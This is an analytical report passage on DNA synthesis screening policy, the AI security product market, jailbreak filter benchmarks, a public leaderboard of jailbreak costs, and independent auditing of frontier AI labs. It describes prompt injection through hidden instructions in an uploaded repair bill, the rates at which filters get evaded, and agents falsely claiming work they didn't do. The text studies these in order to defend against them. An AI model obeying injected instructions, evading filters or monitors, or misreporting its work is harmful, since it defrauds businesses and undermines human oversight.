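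The replacement came on November 5, 2026, 15 months late. It takes full effect in October 2027, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that campaigned for the tool that became the Common Mechanism. Under the new policy, researchers with federal life-science funding must buy DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders and use screening software approved by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

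Under government testing, a supplier cannot shop around for a lenient assessor, as it can under Common Criteria and the payment card standard. But the testing depends on NIST having enough staff and money, and the policy makes NIST's duties subject to available funding. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, quotes the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy, who welcomes the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubts that the money will arrive. When Trump revoked Biden's order, NIST had not yet produced the screening standards that the order assigned to it.

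The policy also creates customers for screening vendors, much as the card companies' rules did for security assessors. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, note that nearly all such vendors are American and want tax incentives and export finance to help them grow. But if NIST approves a free tool as well, vendors will find it hard to charge for comparing sequences alone. They may do better selling customer checks and expert review, which suppliers must otherwise do themselves.

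Britain and the European Union have taken different approaches. The table shows the European proposal as Mehta and Hopkins described it in October 2026, when they expected it to be adopted in 2027.

| Place | Latest measure | Who has to comply | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy of November 2026 | Researchers with federal life-science funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them | Loss of funding |
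| Britain | Guidance of October 2024 | Nobody, because it is voluntary | None |
| European Union | Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025 | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Up to 5% of annual global revenue |

### Whether a mandate is needed

The American policy does not cover private buyers. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Many suppliers will probably screen all their customers rather than run two systems, but a company that sells only to private customers has little reason to screen them.

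Defenders of the voluntary system can point out that it gave the industry a common standard before the government had one, and that no attack using DNA from a commercial supplier is publicly known. Some sceptics think that even the present checks are largely for show, because universities already supervise their researchers. Others argue that making a pathogen takes practical skill as well as materials ordered online. The trial of AI help for laboratory novices gives this view some support.

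Because attacks are rare, their absence is weak evidence of good protection. Even if the risk of an attack were 1% a year, there would be about an 84% chance of seeing none in the 17 years since the IGSC was founded. The argument therefore has to rest on incentives and on how many suppliers take part.

Large suppliers, including Twist and Ginkgo, have endorsed laws that would make screening compulsory. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* argues that a mandate would give companies that already screen an advantage over those unwilling to. Companies rarely ask for regulation, so their support suggests that competing with careless rivals does cost them money. Their support may also reflect self-interest, since a large company can spread the cost of compliance over more orders than a small one. Mehta and Hopkins warn that rules could entrench the biggest suppliers,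 though free tools and public standards would reduce that risk.

The possible benefit of screening is large compared with its cost. If screening cost 5% of the industry's sales, or about $300 million a year, it would be worth the money if it reduced the yearly chance of a $1 trillion pandemic by 0.03 percentage points. Nobody can measure whether it does, but anyone who rejects screening as too expensive would have to be confident that the reduction is smaller.

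The case for mandatory screening is stronger than the case for voluntary screening, because the voluntary system worked best for companies with a reputation to protect, and a law could reach the others. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, praised the voluntary guidance in 2010 and urged the government to resist stricter oversight. In 2021 she testified in favour of a Maryland bill, later withdrawn, that would have required suppliers to be certified.

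An American law would not reach every supplier either. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American buyers account for 30% to 40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA, and that American rules could reduce the risk from about half of all orders if foreign suppliers also screened orders from outside the United States. Gronvall points out that the new federal policy leaves out benchtop machines already in use, and that people can modify DNA without ordering it from anyone. She considers screening necessary but wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in a natural pandemic too.

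Congress has two bipartisan bills on screening, which will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes them first. NTI wants the sponsors to combine them into one law covering every supplier, reseller and maker of benchtop machines that sells to American or foreign customers.

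## Companies that sell security for AI systems

A business that runs an AI assistant has reason to pay for protection, because it could lose money, data or customers if someone tricks the assistant. More than a hundred companies now sell such protection in Britain alone, but few of their products protect the frontier models themselves.

### What the products do

Suppose an insurer uses a hosted model to build an agent that handles claims. The agent answers questions, reads documents customers upload, looks up policies and issues small refunds. The insurer worries about jailbreaks and about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads. If an uploaded repair bill contains a hidden instruction to approve the claim, the model may follow it as if it came from the insurer.

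If the insurer bought every kind of protection on sale, a claim would pass through these steps:

1. An input filter checks the customer's message and documents for signs of an attack.
2. The insurer's software adds its own instructions and sends everything to the model's provider.
3. If the model asks to use a tool, for example to issue a refund, a permission system checks whether the assistant is allowed to.
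4. An output filter checks the model's reply for private data or forbidden advice before the customer sees it.
5. A monitoring system records each step, so that staff can notice odd behaviour and work out later what happened.

Some companies sell tools for testing AI systems before launch. According to *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode* (Otto, 2026), Dreadnode's software runs more than 100 known attack methods against a model or agent and ranks the weaknesses it finds by severity. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo* describes a similar tool from Promptfoo that programmers use while building a product. If they change an assistant's instructions, they can rerun the same attacks to check for new weaknesses.

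A dedicated filter is usually a small AI model trained on harmful and ordinary messages. It scores each message and blocks those that score above a chosen threshold. A business can also ask a general-purpose model to judge whether a message is harmful.

Permission products deal with the accounts, keys and tools that agents use. *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million* (Townsend, 2026) describes one that checks an agent's add-ons and outside tools for malicious instructions and for permissions broader than the task requires.

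Monitoring is useful even when nobody is attacking, because an agent with a valid login and approved tools can still make a bad decision or claim to have done work it didn't do. Fiddler's software traces an agent's decisions, flags changes in its behaviour and keeps records for auditors.

CrowdStrike, which is buying Fiddler and Dreadnode, has announced a switch that lets staff stop any agent. The switch works outside the model, so the agent cannot alter it. George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, argues that companies will deploy more agents if they are certain they can stop them. If he is right, total harm might not fall even if each agent becomes safer, because companies would be running more of them.

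### Protecting a business or protecting the model

All these products run on the insurer's side and inspect only its traffic. Traffic from a hacker with an account at Anthropic or OpenAI never passes through them, so they could not have stopped the Russian hackers or the ShinyHunters affiliates from using Claude. They also do nothing to prevent distillation or the theft of weights.

AI labs mostly build protection against misuse themselves. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced a system that looks for misuse while keeping the stored data in cloud facilities the customer controls. Anthropic developed it with more than 100 customers and three large cloud companies. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and 5.1 without the 30-day storage that Anthropic introduced in June. Anthropic says it needs some way to monitor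 traffic because stolen customer credentials are otherwise hard to detect.

Nearly all of the market seems to serve businesses that use AI rather than frontier labs, though no official figure divides it between the two. *Securing AI’s M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*, by an analyst at the market research company Forrester, lists eight large purchases of AI security start-ups and describes them all as focused on AI in business. British specialists name a bank and a consumer goods company among their customers. The imbalance is unsurprising because businesses that use AI far outnumber frontier labs.

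### How many providers there are

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has published two counts of companies that sell security for AI systems in the country, one in its *AI and software cyber security market analysis* (2025) and one in its *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026* (2026). The table also shows two larger groups for comparison.

| Companies active in Britain | 2025 report | 2026 report | Increase |
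|---|---|---|---|
| AI security providers | 66 | 111 | 68% |
| of which specialists | 14 | 32 | 129% |
| of which broader security or technology firms | 52 | 79 | 52% |
| Software security providers | 960 | 1,141 | 19% |
| All cyber security firms | 2,165 | 2,603 | 20% |

Part of the rise in AI security providers may come from better counting. For the first count, the researchers listed 303 companies and used a language model to read the websites of the 268 whose sites were usable. They judged that 108 offered security for AI, and found that 66 of those were active in Britain. DSIT called the method experimental and the count indicative. For the second count, they used more web data, revised their categories and searched further for AI and software security providers.

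DSIT describes the increase as significant market growth but does not estimate how much of it came from the new methods. A rough estimate is possible using software security providers, because the researchers searched harder for them too, and their number rose 19%. If that rise came entirely from better counting, and better counting raised the number of AI security providers by the same proportion, the 66 AI security providers would have become about 79. The remaining 32 of the 45 additional companies would then be real growth.

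However, a better search probably helps more in a new field, where companies are small and describe their products in different ways. About 33 of the 45 added companies have fewer than 50 staff. Companies this small are the most likely to be new, but an earlier search was also most likely to miss them.

Other evidence suggests that demand is growing. One very small security firm told DSIT's researchers that it had done one AI job the previous year and 14 or 15 in the current one. Real growth therefore probably explains a good part of the rise, though the counts cannot show whether it explains a third of the rise or nearly all of it.

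The increase in specialists is harder to interpret because the definition may have changed. The 2025 report's summary defined them as companies focused "exclusively" on AI security, while the 2026 report included those focused on it "primarily or exclusively". The 2025 report did not define them consistently, so the new wording may have had little effect. Either way, fewer than a third of the 111 providers are specialists. The others include consultancies, cloud companies and established security vendors that have added AI to what they already sell.

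Companies that specialise in AI security were still very small in 2025. DSIT estimated that the 14 it found had a combined 277 staff and £68.6 million in revenue, about 0.5% of the £13.2 billion earned by the British cyber security sector. The whole AI security market was larger because broader firms also sold in it, but DSIT could not tell how much of their revenue came from AI security.

Other measures are even less precise. Commercial directories list hundreds of products worldwide, but they rely heavily on vendors' own descriptions. Investment totals reflect investors' hopes more than sales. AIR Security, for example, had raised $50 million by the time it publicly announced itself.

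### What the providers say about demand

DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026) reports a survey of 50 AI security providers, which the research company Pye Tait conducted for the British government, mostly by telephone, between November 2025 and January 2026. Pye Tait approached 127 companies, including some outside the official count, and interviewed senior staff at those that agreed. It did not weight the answers to match the market, and only some of the 50 companies answered each question.

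Providers that had seen strong interest from clients most often attributed it to a wish to prevent data breaches. Many also mentioned disruption to services, attacks through suppliers, and regulation. Providers that had seen weak interest said that clients did not see security as a priority, underestimated the risk, or thought their existing protection was enough. DSIT warns that few providers answered these questions.

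These are sellers' explanations of their customers' behaviour. A client that considers a product and decides it isn't worth the price may look to the seller like one that underestimates the risk. Sellers also don't all agree about why clients buy. A small firm interviewed for the 2026 sector study said about 90% of its customers wanted cyber security because a contract required it, and that they almost never wanted it to be more secure. The firm was talking about cyber security in general, but AI security providers often sell to the same companies.

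Pye Tait also asked what, apart from money, would encourage providers to offer more AI security services. Of the 47 companies that answered, about 33 (about 70%) said much stronger demand from clients, and about 24 (51%) said legislation. With so few answers, each percentage could be off by about ten points even if the 47 were a random sample of the 111 providers.

By contrast, only 33% of the 193 software security providers that answered the same question named client demand, while 55% named legislation. AI security providers seem to lack customers more than anything else, since none gave cost or time as a reason for limiting what they offer. Legislation could bring them customers, as the payment card standard did for its assessors. A few providers suggested that public buyers or insurers could do the same by requiring AI security.

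Providers estimated the yearly cost to a typical client for 236 AI security services. About 35% were free, and 37% cost at least £50,000, compared with 7% of software security services. The free ones may include trials and extras that come with other products. DSIT concludes that cost is unlikely to be a significant barrier for smaller organisations. This seems optimistic, because more than half of the paid services cost at least £50,000, and a small business may need one of those.

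The services also vary a great deal. The most common was penetration testing, in which specialists attack a client's system with permission. Many providers described custom or experimental methods, especially for protecting AI systems already in use. Without shared methods, clients will find it hard to compare offers.

### Who is buying the start-ups

Large security companies have bought many of the specialists. The table below starts with eight deals that Forrester listed, all from an 18-month period ending in 2025. Their prices total about $2.6 billion, although several are estimates.

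Acquisitions continued in 2026. *SailPoint acquires AI agent security startup Entro for reported $200M* (Deutscher, 2026) and *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (Palmer, 2026) describe deals for two companies that help businesses control agents' access. CrowdStrike did not disclose the prices of Fiddler and Dreadnode, so Otto takes them from the Wall Street Journal.

| Start-up | Buyer | Main use | Reported price |
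|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | General AI security | $650 million |
| Robust Intelligence | Cisco | Testing models | About $500 million |
| Aim Security | Cato Networks | Controlling how staff use AI | $300 million to $350 million |
| Lakera | Check Point | Filters for models and agents | About $300 million |
| Pangea | CrowdStrike | Detecting attacks on AI | $260 million |
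| Prompt Security | SentinelOne | Monitoring how staff use AI | About $250 million |
| CalypsoAI | F5 | Protecting models in use | $180 million |
| Apex Security | Tenable | Managing risks from AI systems | About $105 million |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | Testing models and agents | Not disclosed (valued at $86 million in 2025) |
| Entro | SailPoint | Controlling agents' access | $200 million |
| Oasis | Cyera | Controlling agents' access | $1 billion (planned in July) |
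| Opaque | Anthropic | Confidential computing | No reported price (valued at about $300 million in February) |
| Fiddler | CrowdStrike | Monitoring agents | $400 million |
| Dreadnode | CrowdStrike | Testing models and agents | $95 million |

The valuations of Promptfoo and Opaque date from their last funding rounds, so the buyers may have paid much more or less. Opaque reported its own valuation (Opaque, 2026). The list is also incomplete. For example, Fortinet bought Virtue AI, which tests and protects agents, in August (SecurityInfoWatch, *Fortinet Acquires Virtue AI to Expand AI Runtime Security*, 2026).

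Forrester explains that the large vendors wanted expert staff, a product they could sell quickly and a few well-known customers. Most of all, they did not want to be the only big vendor with nothing to offer in AI security. That would be reason enough to buy a start-up whose product worked only moderately well, so the prices they paid are poor evidence that the products are effective. The start-ups faced tight customer budgets and different rules in each country, which made it attractive to sell the company early.

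Large firms began buying specialist AI security companies while the market was still forming. This lets customers get AI protection from a vendor they already use, with fewer products to connect. But when a filter is one feature of a large package, customers have less reason to compare it with a rival's. Antivirus software went through a similar change when Microsoft built it into Windows, but that change took about two decades.

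The labs' purchases of security companies may also make testing less independent. OpenAI plans to build Promptfoo's testing into Frontier, its platform for business agents, and says it will keep improving the free, open-source version. A company comparing OpenAI's models with a rival's may now prefer a tester that OpenAI does not own.

Opaque came out of the University of California, Berkeley, in 2021 and sold businesses a platform for running AI models and agents with confidential computing, according to SiliconANGLE's *Opaque buys post-quantum cryptographic AI tech from Abu Dhabi’s TII* (2026). 三村's *Anthropic、機密AI企業Opaque Systemsの技術・人材を獲得* (2026) reports that Anthropic has now taken on Opaque's team and that Opaque is winding down its business. Anthropic wants the technology to secure agents' work, according to LeMagIT's *IA et informatique confidentielle* (2026). Anthropic's customers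 may benefit, but businesses that want this protection from an independent firm have one fewer to choose from.

These deals are still a small share of the security industry's mergers and acquisitions. SecurityWeek counted 426 in 2025, of which 13 involved AI companies, up from eight the year before.

### How well the filters work

Filters are the easiest of these products to test from outside. A researcher can send the same harmful and harmless messages to several filters, then count the harmful ones each filter misses and the harmless ones it blocks.

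*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (2025) found that specialised filters on the market recognised some known jailbreaks but sometimes detected almost none of the harmful messages when the attack was new or the user asked a harmful question directly. General-purpose models did much better when the researchers just asked them whether a message was harmful.

*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) found, more encouragingly, that filters could often block most existing jailbreaks, so research that tests a model without its filter may exaggerate the danger. The best filters detected jailbreaks well and raised few false alarms, but others blocked too many harmless messages. The two studies are compatible because most of the jailbreaks in the second were not designed to get past a filter. Attackers who know that a business uses a filter will look for jailbreaks designed to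 get past it.

The broadest comparison, *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), tested 33 systems from 17 developers, including dedicated filters, such as Lakera Guard, and general-purpose models used as filters, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to the paper, earlier comparisons were often biased towards a vendor and left out cost and delay.

The typical general-purpose model detected more jailbreaks than the typical dedicated filter in three of the four sets of examples, and raised fewer false alarms. But it was slower, and the leading hosted models cost ten to 100 times as much as a dedicated filter. The two best dedicated detectors beat all the general-purpose models on prompt injection.

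Specialist vendors still have a market, at least where speed and cost matter or prompt injection is the main worry. Their position could weaken quickly if general-purpose models become cheaper, and the labs that make those models would then compete with the vendors for the same customers.

A persistent attacker can often get past even a good filter. Suppose a filter catches 90% of attempts and the attempts are independent. An attacker has about a 65% chance of getting at least one through in ten tries, and about a 90% chance in 22. Real attempts are not independent, since a filter that catches one version of an attack will often catch similar ones, but attackers also learn from their failures. Blocking an account after a few detected attempts would help more than a small improvement in the filter.

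False alarms accumulate too, especially with agents. If a filter wrongly stops 1% of harmless steps, it rarely interrupts a chatbot that gives one answer, but an agent on a 50-step task has about a 39% chance of at least one false alarm. A business may respond by making the filter less strict, which lets more attacks through.

These tests cover filters, so their results are weak evidence about monitoring or permission products. Permissions have the clear advantage that they do not depend on recognising an attack. If the insurer's assistant can refund at most £100 per claim, someone who gets past every filter still cannot obtain more than that on one claim. The limit does not prevent many small fraudulent refunds, so the insurer would also need a daily limit on total refunds or a person to review unusual patterns.

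## Outside testers and auditors of frontier models

Researchers can compare commercial filters because anyone can buy one. A frontier model is harder to examine, since an outsider with an ordinary account cannot access unreleased versions, versions without safeguards or the developer's internal records. Developers decide who gets more access, and they choose from a small group of organisations.

### Three kinds of tester

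Commercial firms such as Irregular, Gray Swan and Haize Labs attack models for a fee. Among the non-profits, METR measures how dangerous a model's abilities could be, Apollo Research looks for deceptive behaviour and SecureBio studies biological risks. The main government testers are Britain's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the field at the end of 2025. The table combines its findings with the usual terms of such work.

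| Tester | Who pays | Access | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial firms | Mostly the developer | Whatever the contract allows, sometimes before release | Mostly the developer, through the contract |
| Non-profits | Donors, and in some cases developers | Usually the same as any customer's, with early or deeper access for a few | The tester if it used only public access, otherwise the contract |
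| Government institutes | Taxpayers | Often early, sometimes including internal documents | The institute, within its agreement with the developer |

All three kinds of tester depend on the same few developers. OpenAI and Anthropic work with outside testers regularly. Google DeepMind uses them too but often doesn't name them, and Meta, Mistral and xAI have been less consistent. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside tests of Chinese models before their release. Commercial firms can also sell to businesses that use AI, but few customers other than the developers need someone to test whether a frontier model can help with biological weapons.

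Few outside organizations test frontier models, and they are small. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on testing frontier models for safety. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo had 15 to 20. The British institute was larger, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding.

Testers rarely get more than a few weeks with a model, and often get only days. Even in the most open trials with METR and Apollo, the developers provided little more than some internal documents, the model's written reasoning, a version with fewer refusals and one staff interview. Early testing by the British and American institutes still found problems that developers fixed before release.

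A developer that dislikes a tester's findings can refuse that tester access to its next model. This puts pressure on testers even when donors or taxpayers fund their work. Government institutes could publish more freely, but most publish little, and the British institute is the main exception.

### A public ranking of safeguards

Once a model is on sale, outsiders can test it without special access. In the week of July 13, 2026, FAR.AI, a Berkeley non-profit, tested the safeguards of four leading models under the same conditions. It looked for general-purpose jailbreaks, meaning ones that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in at least one area, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

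Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, estimated that finding a jailbreak that met their standard cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of 1,000 jailbreaks assembled at random, 63 met the standard on Grok and 18 on Gemini. Of 500 more chosen with expert guidance, 385 met it on Grok and 231 on Gemini. The researchers found none that met it on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, even with that guidance.

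FAR.AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that if the two stronger models have such a weakness, finding it by the same method would probably cost more than $14,000. This doesn't prove the models are secure. Even if 0.2% of random attempts worked, a tester who made 1,000 would have about a one in seven chance of finding none that did. FAR.AI also left out some stronger kinds of attack. Its dollar figures measure the effort of an attacker who already has its tools, not a market price.

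The July results apply only to the versions on sale that week, and FAR.AI promised to update the ranking as developers released new models. In August, F5 Labs' *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap, Security Is Not* also put Claude Fable 5 at the top of its security index and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. F5 sells protection for AI systems and benefits from publicity about weak ones, but that gives it no obvious reason to favor one developer over another.

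Like the independent antivirus tests, the ranking revealed differences that buyers could hardly have measured themselves. But buyers may not act on it, because a company choosing a model to answer customers' emails loses nothing if a stranger uses the same model to plan an attack. FAR.AI suggests that governments use its minimum standard when they buy AI, which would give developers a commercial reason to meet it.

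Attackers can also use a public ranking to choose a model, just as they could use test results to choose a DNA supplier. The danger is smaller here because an attacker can easily try several models even without a ranking. FAR.AI shared the full evidence privately with the developers concerned.

Developers sometimes respond to such findings. In 2025 FAR.AI told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic that their models would try to persuade people to accept extremist ideas. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, a FAR.AI update, reports that later versions did this much less. The companies may already have been working on the problem, but the private warnings at least gave them a chance to fix it.

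### The proposal for frontier AI auditing

Jailbreak tests cannot show how well a company guards its weights or whether it follows its own safety rules. Miles Brundage and colleagues propose audits that would cover both. Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, now works at AVERI, a non-profit that promotes such audits, and several co-authors work for organisations that could carry them out. They therefore have a stake in the idea, though they also know the most about current testing.

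The auditors would examine four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse of the company's models
- harmful behaviour that nobody intended, such as an agent deleting important files
- theft of, or tampering with, models and data
- harm that develops through people's use of AI, such as emotional dependence.

For each risk, outside auditors would check the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry standards. They would look at the whole company, because a developer might protect its public service well but store its model weights carelessly, or give one large customer a version with weaker safeguards. A change to a filter can also make an earlier finding wrong, so each conclusion would lapse when the conditions it relied on changed.

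The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in the audit's conclusions. An audit at a high level could still find that a company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Length | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system and a few internal documents | Much of what the company says | $300,000 to $600,000 |
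| AAL-2 | Several months or more | Internal safety documents, samples of logs, and interviews across the company | That the samples are typical and the company is not lying | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, including their weights, and all relevant staff and decisions | That the monitoring tools work and no very sophisticated deception is under way | Several million dollars a year |
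| AAL-4 | Continuous | All of this, plus surprise inspections and checks on the hardware | That the verification methods have no unknown flaws | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues call the costs very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 for every frontier developer and AAL-2 soon for the leading ones. In January 2026, they thought only AAL-1 was achievable immediately. They thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if large investments began soon.

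If ten developers each bought a $1 million audit every year, the market would be worth $10 million a year. That could support a few small firms, but a large industry would probably develop only if a government required more expensive audits.

To keep auditors independent, the proposal would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit. Their pay could not depend on the audit's result, and their firms would have to keep auditing separate from consulting. Staff would have to wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits. A supervisory body, modelled on the one that inspects American financial auditors, could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

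Auditors should also avoid relying heavily on one client. Other fields usually limit any one client to 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An auditor that worked only for frontier developers and charged them equally would need ten clients to meet a 10% limit and seven to meet a 15% limit. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a looser limit may be necessary because there are so few potential clients.

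The proposal doesn't settle who should pay, which is the most important question. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay. For the lower levels, the paper lists insurers, a regulator-run fund and an industry levy as possible sources, but recommends only urgent research.

### What happened when auditors stopped working for their clients

The best evidence on this question comes from pollution audits of factories. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement in a two-year randomised experiment with 473 plants.

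The researchers left 240 plants under the usual system. For the other 233, they changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of the measurements.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were more accurate earned more.

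Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the usual system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particles in smoke, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Across all the pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit, often just below it.

The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly when the plant was not their customer. This is strong evidence that the incentives, and not just a few dishonest firms, caused the false readings.

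About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups. Pollution averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower in the group with the new arrangement, and the dirtiest plants had improved most. These plants had good reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator had often punished serious violations, sometimes by having a plant's electricity or water cut off.

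Prices help to explain the false readings. Plants under the usual system paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 ($800). Many auditors had evidently not taken all the measurements. The fixed fee, 45,000 rupees ($900), exceeded that cost. Unlike buyers in a market for lemons, who want quality, the plants wanted a clean report, and a careless auditor could supply one more cheaply.

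Gujarat already had several of the protections now proposed for AI. Auditors needed a certificate, which they had to renew every two years and could lose for false reports. They could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. These rules achieved little while plants chose and paid the auditors. Brundage and colleagues are therefore right to treat payment as urgent, but their other safeguards may do little until how auditors are paid changes.

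Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes in the experiment together, so they could not separate the effects of random assignment, higher pay and repeat checks. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

AI audits are harder to check than pollution audits. A college can repeat a pollution reading with the same equipment a few days later, and the law sets a numerical limit. Much of an AI audit is a judgement about a company's decisions. If each audit costs $1 million, fully rechecking one in five would add an average of $200,000 per audit. Tests of safeguards are easier to repeat, so rankings like FAR.AI's could provide a partial check on auditors, for example by showing that safeguards an auditor had praised could be broken for $58.

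AI auditors may also have more reputation to lose than the small firms in Gujarat, because a few well-known organisations do most of the auditing. But the risk to Arthur Andersen's reputation did not protect investors in Enron, the energy company it audited. Enron paid the firm about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting before collapsing in an accounting scandal.

### Objections from developers and sceptics

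Developers have trade secrets to protect, and publishing how a safeguard works can help people get around it. Supporters of audits reply that financial auditors and companies negotiating mergers already handle secrets under strict contracts, sometimes on the other company's premises. An auditor can also read a full document and publish only a conclusion. METR read the unredacted version of one of Anthropic's risk reports and could then say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. These arguments answer much of the secrecy objection for limited audits, but they are less convincing for AAL-3, where the auditor sees nearly everything.

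More access also makes the auditor a target, as Anthropic's vendors were in the Mythos Preview case. A tester with insecure systems could do real harm if it had a copy of a model that never refuses. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping the model on their own computers and giving testers monitored devices. Anthropic and the British institute have also tried software that uses the confidential-computing features of Nvidia's chips to keep each side's secrets from the other. They tried it only on small systems that were not in commercial use. The risk is a reason to limit access to weights, which most tests do not need.

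A shortage of skilled people may be harder to solve. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Brundage and colleagues think specialist subcontractors, academics and automated tests could make basic audits widely available, but agree that testers could not immediately provide the highest-level audits to everyone. The shortage also makes it harder to keep auditors independent, because many experts own shares in AI companies and assigning auditors at random works only if several are competent to do each job.

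Sceptics also worry that companies will buy favourable reports as advertising. A company can choose a friendly tester, narrow the scope and publish only the flattering parts. In December 2025 a group of evaluators, including METR, SecureBio and RAND, formed the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on common standards. Its first standard requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and forbids payment that depends on the results. Such rules make a misleading report easier to spot, but a company could still hire the most lenient evaluator that follows them. The Gujarat experiment suggests that not letting companies choose their evaluators would do more to prevent misleading reports.

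### What laws require in late 2026

No American state yet requires a frontier developer to have completed an independent audit. California and New York adopted laws in 2025 that require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Neither law requires independent audits (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026). New York legislators originally included such a requirement but removed it after months of negotiations, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

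California's frontier AI law trusts companies to design their own safeguards but gives the government more power to check what they say. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, concludes that the state will need to strengthen its network of evaluators. Companies covered by the law must disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any.

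Illinois became the first state to require audits when its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Large developers will then need an audit every year.

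Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and that the developer must publish a summary of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. But the developer still hires the auditor, as plants did in Gujarat. The audit checks whether the developer follows its own safety plan, so a developer with an undemanding plan could pass easily.

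The European Union currently comes closer to requiring outside tests. Developers that sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to independent evaluations of their riskiest models, and signing helps them show they comply with the AI Act. But signing is voluntary, and signatories must get the evaluations only if they can find qualified evaluators. Brundage and colleagues noted in January that Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed.

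The American government has relied on companies' promises. In December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the commitments are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. If one auditor worked only for these six companies and charged them equally, each would provide about 17% of its fees, which is above the usual limits for a single client.

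Some developers want the law to require outside evaluation. OpenAI endorsed a plan for mandatory outside reviews in September (CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*), and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation in November that also includes outside testing. A law would impose the same cost on their competitors, but it would work much better if it also specified who chooses the auditor.

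## Restricted cyber models and AI labs as sellers of defence

AI labs choose who tests their models before release, and since April 2026 they have also chosen who may use the strongest ones for security work. Anthropic and OpenAI give selected defenders earlier or less restricted access so these defenders can find and fix flaws before attackers have equally good tools. The labs also make money from this access.

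### Project Glasswing

In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic announced on April 7 that 11 other organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, would use Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software. More than 40 others that build or maintain such software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software.

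Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale because the skills that help a defender find a flaw also help an attacker, and the company did not yet have safeguards that could block only the attackers. The model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. It also found a flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Developers have since fixed both flaws.

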